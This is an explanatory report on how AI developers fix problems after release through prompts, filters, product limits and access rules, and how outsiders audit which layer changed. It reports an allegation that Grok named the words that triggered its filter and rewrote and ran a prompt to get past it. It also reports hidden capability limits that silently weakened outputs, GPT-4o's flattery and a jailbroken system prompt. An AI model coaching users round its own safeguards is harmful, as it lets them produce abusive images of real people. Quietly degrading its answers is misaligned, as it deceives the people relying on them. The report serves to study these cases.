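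Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while denying that use to everyone else (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

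Anthropic gave separate reasons for having the limits and for hiding them. In the system card, it said it was concerned about speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the limits were also meant to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips and erode the lead of the US and its allies.

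Anthropic explained the secrecy in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that visible safeguards take time to build because they have to be robust to users' probing. It said it could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives.

This argument has some merit. An attacker who sees a refusal knows the attempt failed and can reword the request until one gets through. Hiding the safeguard removes that signal, although a careful attacker could still compare Fable 5's answers with another model's. But secrecy also makes each false positive worse. Without a fallback notice, a researcher might trust the weakened code and use a week of computing time on it, instead of rephrasing the question or switching to a different model.

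Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the launch. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 from that week. Programmers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. It told Goldman in a statement that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which fits its claim that visible safeguards have to be broader.

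Fable 5 launched with the hidden limits, so only the later change to visible fallback counts as a post-release fix. Anthropic replaced components that altered Fable 5's own computation with a change in F, the classifiers and their fallback. The weights appear to have stayed the same throughout, so a copy taken on 9 June would match one taken a week later. Neither copy would include the hidden limits that users complained about or the visible fallback that replaced them, so both would help with AI development as fully as the weights allowed.

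Lambert said the change addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust. Willison welcomed it too, though he wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered the limits legitimate even if Anthropic's motive was partly commercial, but called the first version a serious mistake. Visible fallback solves the problem for benchmarking, since testers can now see which model answered. It does not address Howard's complaint that only Anthropic may use its best model for this work.

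The restriction remains in force, and Anthropic also applies it to Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists "frontier_llm" as one of the categories that can appear in a refusal. Anthropic charges for refusals in this category even when the model has written nothing, which it says is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge may partly make up for the loss of secrecy, because every failed probe now costs money. Anthropic doesn't publish its false-positive rate, but it says it charges this way only for categories where it measures few false positives, so the increase it warned of in June may have been small or temporary.

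### Safety summaries in ChatGPT

Hidden prompt modification was meant to make Fable 5 less useful for certain requests. By contrast, OpenAI adds text to some ChatGPT conversations to give the model information from earlier chats that it would otherwise lack. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 14 May 2026) calls these texts safety summaries.

Suppose a user writes on Monday that he wants to hurt a former colleague, then opens a new chat on Thursday and asks how to find out where someone lives. The question is ordinary by itself, and Thursday's chat alone gives a model no reason to be careful.

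For such cases, OpenAI trained a separate model to write short, factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT receives a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time. The notes are not meant for personalisation or general memory. Given Monday's note, ChatGPT can decline to help find the address and try to calm the situation. OpenAI consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

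OpenAI tested the updates on simulated high-risk conversations. Across separate conversations, the safe-response performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the underlying scores, so a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe responses to about 30%, or from 60% to 91%. If OpenAI meant percentage points, the gain would be larger. As in OpenAI's tests of the October 2025 update, the cases were deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use.

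OpenAI also evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times, and they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to treat a user as a risk without cause. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between answers written with and without the notes.

A safety summary, like a line in a system prompt, changes the model's input and not its weights. But the summary concerns one user, and the harness supplies it only when needed.

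Besides adding this context to the input, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use it more carefully and to notice warning signs that build up within one conversation. In long single conversations, safe-response performance improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Those gains probably came mainly from training, since the model could already read the earlier messages.

To separate the two effects, a tester could run the checkpoints from before and after the training, each with and without the notes. These invented results show what might happen when risk emerges across separate chats:

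| Checkpoint | Safe responses without notes | Safe responses with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% |
| After training | 52% | 75% |

Here, the full update raises safe responses from 50% to 75%, but a stolen copy of the later checkpoint would reach only 52% because the thief doesn't have the notes. Most of what the model learned in training was how to use those notes. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of this kind, so the real split between input and weights is unknown. Within one long conversation, though, the copy would keep any improvement that came from training, because the warning signs would still be in the text it reads.

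## Product limits, default settings and surrounding code

The harness that gives ChatGPT its safety summaries also controls how long a model reasons, how much of the conversation it sees and which features a user can open. A developer can change all of these without training the model or rewriting its instructions. Some changes fix a fault in the product's code or settings, while others leave a fault in the model and restrict who may use the product, for what and for how long.

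### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that Claude had got worse at programming. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from that April, traces the complaints to three changes to the product. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and another product, Claude Cowork.

On 4 March, Anthropic made the first change, lowering Claude Code's default effort setting to medium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code sends this setting with each request, and a higher setting lets the model reason for longer. Opus 4.6 had launched in February with high effort as the default, and it sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster.

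Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible with a startup notice and an on-screen selector, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. It also caches text the model has already processed, which makes the next request cheaper if it begins with the same text. The cache expires when a session sits idle. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, since the model would have to process the whole history again anyway. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, gave the extreme case of a user who returns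 to a session of 900,000 tokens and uses up much of their allowance with one message.

Claude Code should have deleted the old reasoning once, but the bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a session contains 30 blocks of reasoning when the user goes to lunch. Under the intended design, Claude Code would keep only the latest block when the user returned and then let the history grow again, but with the bug the history never held more than one block.

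For example, the model might have worked out before lunch that a payment function must round down because of a tax rule. In the afternoon, the rounding would still be in the code but the reason for it would be missing from the model's history, so the model might "correct" the rounding. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Because the bug deleted text at every turn, the history also no longer matched the cache. Anthropic thinks this is why some people's usage allowances ran out unusually fast. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

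The third change was a prompt fix for Opus 4.7's tendency to write at length, which Anthropic also restrained through training and changes to the product. On 16 April, the day it released the model, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. It then ran a wider set of evaluations, removing prompt lines to see the effect of each, and on one evaluation the instruction caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

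A 3% drop on one unnamed evaluation is weak evidence of serious damage, and Anthropic says the instruction did harm in combination with other prompt changes. But a line of text is easy to withdraw, so there was little reason to wait for better evidence. Anthropic wrote the instruction to address a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, an instruction file that Claude Code reads, so that changes written for one model apply only to that model.

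In the earlier notation, the first two faults were in h and the third was in s. Anthropic fixed each one where it arose, without changing θ.

### Why users blamed the model

A programmer who uses Claude Code sees only what it writes and does. A model that reasons less, or can't see its earlier reasoning, makes the same sort of mistakes as a weaker model. Different people had different problems at different times, which made the cause harder to find.

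| Period in 2026 | Active change | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–26 March | Medium effort | Those on the default setting |
| 26 March–7 April | Medium effort and the caching bug | Those on the default setting, and those left idle for over an hour |
| 7–10 April | Caching bug | Those left idle for over an hour |
| 10–16 April | None of the three | None, if the user had installed the repaired version |
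| 16–20 April | Brevity instruction | Those using any of the three models |

On 8 April, two programmers could honestly disagree about whether Claude had got worse if only one of them took long breaks. Anyone who tried Opus 4.7 in Claude Code during its first four days got the new model and the brevity instruction together, with no easy way to separate their effects.

Anthropic also had trouble diagnosing the problem. It began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the complaints. Many employees were running different builds from the public one. Even when staff tested public builds, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the caching bug in most command-line sessions. The bug had passed human and automated code review, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find its cause. When the company later had its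 models review the faulty code with the surrounding code as context, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The API was unaffected because the faults were in what Claude Code sent to it. Programmers who called Opus 4.6 directly chose the effort setting and decided which reasoning to send back, so the same weights could work normally in their applications while working badly in Claude Code. Businesses that had built products with the Agent SDK were affected, since they used Anthropic's harness as well as the model.

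The users were right that something had changed. In an independent audit described by InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her data fit the postmortem well, but she could not have identified the cause from them alone, because new weights might have produced the same pattern.

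Some users doubted parts of Anthropic's account. One commenter suspected that the company deleted old reasoning mainly to save money, not to reduce delays. Another user reported that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic said it had withdrawn them. That user quoted the phrase "short and concise", which differs from the word limits in the postmortem, so Anthropic may have removed one instruction and kept another.

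The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* links the episode to earlier complaints. Users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, which OpenAI denied, and infrastructure bugs had caused an earlier decline in Claude. The Decoder concludes that when a model seems to get worse, the cause is often a change in the tools around it. It is sensible to suspect the tools first, but when ChatGPT began flattering people in April 2025, OpenAI had changed the weights.

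For Claude Code, Anthropic promised to evaluate every prompt change on each model and to release risky changes gradually. It also reset every subscriber's usage allowance.

### Shorter conversations in Bing

Anthropic could undo the faults because it had introduced them in its own product. When a fault comes from the model, a developer can still limit the situations in which users encounter it. Microsoft did this in February 2023, shortly after launching a chatbot in its Bing search engine.

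Microsoft's chatbot had been available for little more than a week when Prakash (2023) reported that it was answering users with anger, fear and confusion. It had told one user, who turned out to be a journalist, that it felt "betrayed and angry". These responses tended to appear in long conversations. On the morning of Friday 17 February, Microsoft was still considering limits, and it introduced them the same day.

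Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a chat cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and the product cleared the context. Microsoft said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Bing sent the recent conversation to the model with each new question, so a strange reply became part of the text that shaped the next one. When a conversation reached the cap, clearing the context removed those replies from the model's input. The weights kept whatever tendency had produced them, but a conversation that would have gone wrong at the twentieth turn now ended before then.

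Within days, Microsoft acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back. It said its internal testing would not typically have turned up such long and intricate sessions. It then raised the cap in steps, first to six turns per session and then, on 8 March, to ten per session and 120 per day. Digital Trends quotes Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi crediting "steady progress" by the engineers. By 25 March the limit was 20 per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

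Mehdi did not say whether that progress included new weights. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an April description of the product's safeguards, still lists the turn limit as a way to prevent "conversational drift" and says the company was looking for other approaches. Microsoft had quadrupled the limit in five weeks without announcing a model that made it unnecessary.

### Gemini stops drawing people

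A year later, Google turned off a feature altogether. Early in February 2024, it had added image generation to the Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 model. Without guidance, image models tend to reproduce stereotypes from their training data, so Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, football players.

*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), by the Google executive responsible for the feature, attributes inaccurate historical pictures to tuning that failed to allow for requests that plainly should not show a range of people. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

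After complaints spread, Google admitted the fault on a Wednesday and announced on Thursday that it was pausing images of people, according to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). On Friday, Raghavan explained what had gone wrong. A pause has the advantage of working even if the developer hasn't found the cause.

It is hard to say which layer the fault was in. Raghavan calls the Gemini app "separate" from Google's underlying models and says Google tuned the feature when building it. That tuning could mean training, hidden additions to users' prompts, or both. If it was in the app, a copy of Imagen 2 used outside the app might have drawn historical figures correctly but kept the stereotypes that the tuning was meant to offset.

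Axios reported that Google expected to release a new version soon, but the pause lasted about six months. In August, Google began letting paying subscribers generate images of people again, starting in English, with a new model called Imagen 3. Gemini still would not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors. Google's *New in Gemini* also mentions technical improvements to the product, better evaluations and more adversarial testing.

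PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024) reported in October that free users had Imagen 3 but still could not use it to generate people. 9to5Google later reported that Google was starting to lift that restriction for them. For months, two people could send the same request to the same image model and get different results because only one of them paid. The restriction on generating people is the only one of the four described here that clearly ended with a replacement model, although Google also improved the product at the same time.

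### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to under-18s

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbot characters, from video-game heroes to imitations of celebrities. Several lawsuits accused the company of endangering children (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18.

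Character.AI gave itself until 25 November to enforce the ban. In the meantime, it limited teenagers' chats to two hours a day and planned to reduce that limit over the following weeks. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms that the ban applied from 25 November. The company enforced the ban less than four weeks after announcing it, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) dates the lawsuits to the previous year.

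To enforce the ban, Character.AI has to know who is under 18. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* reports that it planned to combine its own model for estimating age with outside services such as Persona. As an invented example, suppose 100,000 users include 10,000 teenagers, and the age check identifies 90% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check would leave 1,000 teenagers in open-ended chat and shut out 4,500 adults until they proved their age. Whether the ban has held in practice depends heavily on Character.AI's real error rates.

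Character.AI replaced teenagers' open-ended chats with a different product rather than a safer model. Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience* describes Stories, in which a teenager picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, and then chooses between branches of a plot. This gives the user much less room to steer a character into a conversation about a subject such as suicide. Adults could still have open-ended conversations, so the ban did not address harm to them.

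### Grok and pictures of real people

In the last week of 2025, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Simple instructions such as "remove her clothes" were enough, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics studied images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 81% of those people presented as women.

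The Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued* explains that the second figure is extrapolated from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000 posts. Sampling error alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, and the researchers could not establish whether the people shown had consented.

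xAI first restricted image creation and editing to paying subscribers, so that anonymous users could not abuse the feature. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. On 14 January, X announced two broader limits. It had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for every user. It also blocked the generation of such images on X in places where they were illegal. Some early coverage, including the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026), described the editing limit as applying only in those places too.

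With the limits in place, Grok's public account no longer produced the flood of images seen earlier in January, but Grok still made sexualised images in private. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. In many cases the reporters had told it that the person was vulnerable or had not consented.

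Reuters could not tell whether changes to the model, changes in policy or chance explained the fall from 82% to 67%. A gap that large would occur at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request when given the same or nearly identical ones, so a stricter limit was possible.

Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and affiliated companies over the images on 23 November 2026. Virginia alleges that Grok blocked some edits but carried out much the same instructions when they were worded differently. It says that when its investigators asked why a request had failed, Grok listed the words that had triggered the filter, drafted a replacement prompt and ran it. No court has tested these claims, and X says that people who made such images worked aggressively to get round its safeguards. If the allegations are accurate, xAI had put a filter in front of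 a model that would still make the images and would help users avoid the filter.

The company later added limits in Britain. Ofcom, the media regulator, said in October 2026 that it had lacked the legal power to investigate how people created illegal images in the standalone Grok service. But after Ofcom raised the matter, the developer, now called SpaceXAI, restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in that service in January. It has since stopped people with UK internet addresses from generating or viewing pornography in the service, and stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom is still investigating X itself.

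SpaceXAI released a new image model, Imagine Image 2.0, in August 2026. iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026) describes more precise editing, smart resizing and better lettering. The company did not present the model as a fix for what happened in January. The British restrictions that Ofcom described in October were limits on the service.

### What a limit can do that retraining cannot

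Retraining produces one set of weights for everyone, and the weights don't record who a user is or where they are, so the product has to supply that information. A developer could train a model to be more careful with teenagers, but the model would still have to infer the user's age from the conversation or receive it from an age check. An access rule can use the age check directly, and a rule based on location can apply British law only in Britain. A developer that can't get this information has to use a broader limit, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality.

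Limits can also take effect immediately, and developers can adjust them gradually. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people a day after admitting the fault, then took half a year to bring the feature back with a new model. Microsoft could raise Bing's limit on chat length by a few turns, watch what happened and raise it again.

How well a limit holds depends partly on how much the product has to detect. Counting to five turns and disabling a feature are easy. Character.AI has to estimate a person's age, which is harder. xAI had to detect requests to show a real person in revealing clothing, however users worded them. That requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes. Google's blunter pause avoided most of that problem, but it also stopped users from making innocent pictures.

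None of these limits removes an ability or a tendency from the weights. Someone running a copy of Bing's model could let a conversation continue for 50 turns, and someone with the January version of Grok's image model could run it without X's filter or geographical block. With Claude Code, the faults themselves were in the product rather than the weights. Someone running a copy of Opus 4.6 from late March would have none of the faults Claude Code users were complaining about, because they would choose the effort setting and write the code that keeps the conversation history themselves.

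## How outsiders can tell which layer a fix changed

Claude Code's users could see that Claude had got worse, but they learned that the harness was at fault only when Anthropic told them. Outsiders usually depend on the developer for this information. This table lists the kinds of evidence they can use, starting with those that identify the layer most directly.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
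|---|---|---|
| Developer's postmortem | Which component changed, when, and often why | The developer chooses what to include |
| Release notes and changelogs | That something changed, and the date | "Improvement" can mean new weights or a new prompt |
| Published prompts with dates | The exact change in wording | Some prompt text is unpublished, and a deleted line doesn't prove retraining |
| The same model in the app and over the API | Whether a behaviour depends on the product | The API can have hidden prompts and filters too |
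| Statistical tests on outputs | That the answers changed | Many layers can produce the same change |

This order does not rank trustworthiness. A company writing a postmortem has a reputation to protect, while an outsider can run a statistical test without relying on the company's word.

Developers publish little of this evidence. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that offer their own models over an API. Eight kept release notes, but these covered launches and prices far more reliably than changes to an existing model's behaviour. Only two companies flagged changes relevant to safety. Seven also ran a chatbot, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version of the model it used. No company gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering an API request was the one in its safety report. One person did the scoring, though a colleague audited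 the evidence, and the scores measure what companies publish, not how carefully they work.

Comparing the same model on two services can sometimes reveal a filter. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default for OpenAI's models, whereas OpenAI's own API does not. If GPT-5 answers a question over OpenAI's API and Azure blocks it, Azure's filter is the most likely cause. If both services refuse, the cause could be the weights or a safeguard that both use.

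### Model equality testing, step by step

An endpoint is an address to which programs send requests for a particular model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two endpoints draw their answers from the same distribution, meaning that any given answer is equally likely from both. A tester can compare a company's API with a trusted copy of the weights, or with the same API at an earlier date.

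1. Choose a fixed set of prompts. The researchers used 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect answers from both endpoints at the same settings. They took an average of ten answers per prompt from each, with up to 50 tokens in each answer.
3. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and count the tokens that match.
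4. Compute a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

`D = (average match within A) + (average match within B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)`

Suppose endpoint A answers a prompt with "a red fox" and "a red dog", and endpoint B answers it with "the red fox" and "the old fox". A's two answers have the same word in two positions, and so do B's. The four pairs that combine an answer from A with one from B match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. So D = 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If the endpoints served the same model, D would tend to be near zero, because answers from different endpoints would match about as often as answers from the same endpoint.

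To judge whether 2 is large, the tester pools the four answers and calculates the distance for each of the three ways to divide them into two pairs. The real division gives 2, and each of the others gives −1. Chance would therefore produce a distance this large one time in three, which is far too often to conclude anything. With 250 answers from each endpoint, the tester can try a thousand random divisions and report a difference only if fewer than 5% of them give a distance at least as large as the real one.

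A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists. In simulations, the median power was 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or quantized (stored with less precise numbers). The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, which differ very little.

The test could also detect retraining. The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia passages. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. Retraining a model to fix one fault may therefore cause detectable changes in its answers on quite different subjects.

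Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave different answers from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. All the endpoints run by Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses Liang's connection and states that the authors shared no results with any of the companies before publication.

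Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found the test less powerful. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5% of the time, which is how often it raises a false alarm on an unchanged model. They also tried asking models to identify themselves, but this became much less accurate when a system prompt told the model that it was Meta's Llama.

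Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so they can only compare an endpoint's current answers with answers they collected from it before the fix. They also need prompts that the fix is likely to affect. Passages from Wikipedia would probably not have revealed Anthropic's June 2026 repair to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, because few of them would have triggered either version of the filter.

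### Audits in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers made these tests cheaper and more sensitive. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to check whether a company's API serves the open-weight model it is supposed to. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The local model scores how likely each answer is, and the tester records where the API's answer ranks. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally common across prompts. The test detected quantized substitutes more reliably than earlier methods, but it requires a copy of the weights.

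*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model without having a copy of it. Some APIs return the chosen token along with the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. In laboratory tests, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They estimate that hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

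Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change, so they could have missed smaller ones.

When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The researchers therefore had dates but no causes. Their method can't tell a model update from a change in the servers or software that run it, and a new system prompt could also change the log probabilities. In one case, though, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which probably meant a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts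 between text and tokens.

The method also works only where an API returns log probabilities. Of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter, 23% did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by searching for "border inputs", prompts for which even a tiny change in the model greatly alters the mix of answers. The tester then monitors the answers to only those prompts, at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods.

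Other audits check whether a company is serving the model it advertises. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests endpoints with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where even wrong answers tend to be repeatable and distinctive. It found that 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms were inconsistent with the models they were supposed to match. In a controlled trial, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and raised no false alarms on 16 endpoints that served the claimed model.

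Honest companies can run the same weights with different hardware, software and settings. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for this by first adjusting for differences that affect all the answers, then looking for an excess of very unlikely answers. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and could detect a company that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. An alarm is therefore more likely to mean a real substitution, but it would not show whether a developer had corrected a fault by retraining its own model or by rewriting a prompt.

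### Why a changed answer doesn't prove changed weights

All these tests measure the answer the user receives, which a change in any layer can affect. Even an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question, because a model's output usually involves some randomness and because the computed probabilities can shift slightly depending on which other requests the server is handling.

In 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become "dumber". In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published that year, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Later researchers have cited the study as evidence of drift, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that it compared explicitly different versions, so it couldn't show that a supposedly unchanged model had changed. They also object that such comparisons take thousands of queries,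 too many for continuous monitoring.

A model's benchmark score can fall even if the model hasn't lost any ability. Suppose a benchmark runs a model's code exactly as written, and the model begins to put formatting marks around each program. Every program now fails, although the code inside the marks may be as good as before. Retraining could have caused the change, but so could a line in the system prompt asking for neatly formatted code. A tester would have to remove the marks and run the code again to check whether it still works, then repeat the test without the system prompt to see whether the prompt caused the change.

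### DeepSeek in its own app and on other machines

With open weights, outsiders can run that kind of comparison themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 as both an online chatbot and weights that anyone could download. Users soon found that it avoided politically sensitive questions about China. Although this behavior was not a post-release fix, it raises the same question of which layer was responsible.

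A tester can ask R1 the same question in DeepSeek's app, through another company that hosts the same weights, and on a private machine. If R1 refuses only in the app, the cause is probably in the app. If it refuses in the same way in all three places, the cause is probably in the weights. If it refuses on the outside host but answers on the private machine, the host may have added its own filter or instructions.

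Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that the refusals persisted when they ran R1 privately, without DeepSeek's online filters. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on these prompts it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply. In 97.3% of cases the reply was a standard passage favourable to China, and in the rest it was an outright refusal. The researchers kept only prompts that triggered this behaviour, so the collection does not show how often R1 censors political questions in general.

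DeepSeek also used filters outside the weights. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested its web chat in March 2025 by reading the traffic between the server and their own browser. They asked 80 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and tried each version five times. DeepSeek's service blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once.

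In 62.2% of those blocks, the model had already begun to answer. The text reached the browser, then the service sent a content-filter signal and the page replaced the answer with an error message. When the researchers asked who leads China, for example, the model's answer would include Xi Jinping's name and the filter would remove it. This is unusually direct evidence that the block came from outside the weights, because the researchers could see both the model's text and the signal that stopped it.

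However, their tests used DeepSeek-V3 with web search on, not R1. Together, the two studies show that DeepSeek restricted political answers in both the weights and the product, but they don't show how much each contributed to what R1's users saw online.

Informal tests can fail to separate the effects of weights and filters. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reports that an 8-billion-parameter version on a laptop answered a request about Xi that the online R1 did not. The laptop version was a distilled model, a smaller one trained to imitate R1. It had different weights and no online filter, and either difference could explain why it answered.

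### Two explanations for GPT-4o's flattery

Outsiders could not run the weights of the sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025, and for several days they had the wrong explanation. After OpenAI changed the prompt overnight, its employee Aidan McLaughlin blamed the system message, writing that "we originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote.

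In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison published two versions of the prompt that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. The earlier one told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the later one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had found the bad line and replaced it.

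Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, described the same two prompts but doubted from the start that their wording fully explained the problem. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that the problem came from the way developers train models to be helpful.

In its postmortem, OpenAI blamed a combination of training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' ratings. Willison added a correction to his post, saying OpenAI had confirmed that the "vibe" line was not the cause and that the new prompt had been a temporary workaround.

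Both explanations fit what users saw, which was flattery after the update and less of it after the prompt change. To decide between them, OpenAI could have run the old and new checkpoints with the old and new prompts and counted flattering answers in all four combinations. These invented results show what each explanation would predict:

| Checkpoint | System prompt | Flattery if the prompt was the cause | Flattery if the weights were the cause |
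|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | At launch | 40% | 5% |
| Before the update | Patched | 5% | 3% |
| After the update | At launch | 40% | 40% |
| After the update | Patched | 5% | 20% |

Users had the updated checkpoint with the launch prompt, which gives 40% whether the prompt or the weights caused the flattery. The best test is to run the earlier checkpoint with the launch prompt, which should also produce flattery only if the prompt was the cause.

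Outsiders already had some evidence of how an earlier checkpoint behaved with the "vibe" line. Other observers told Willison that the line had been in the prompt long before the fault appeared. If so, people had used that checkpoint with the line for some time without a similar outcry. This is strong evidence that the line was not the sole cause, although other parts of the prompt might have changed.

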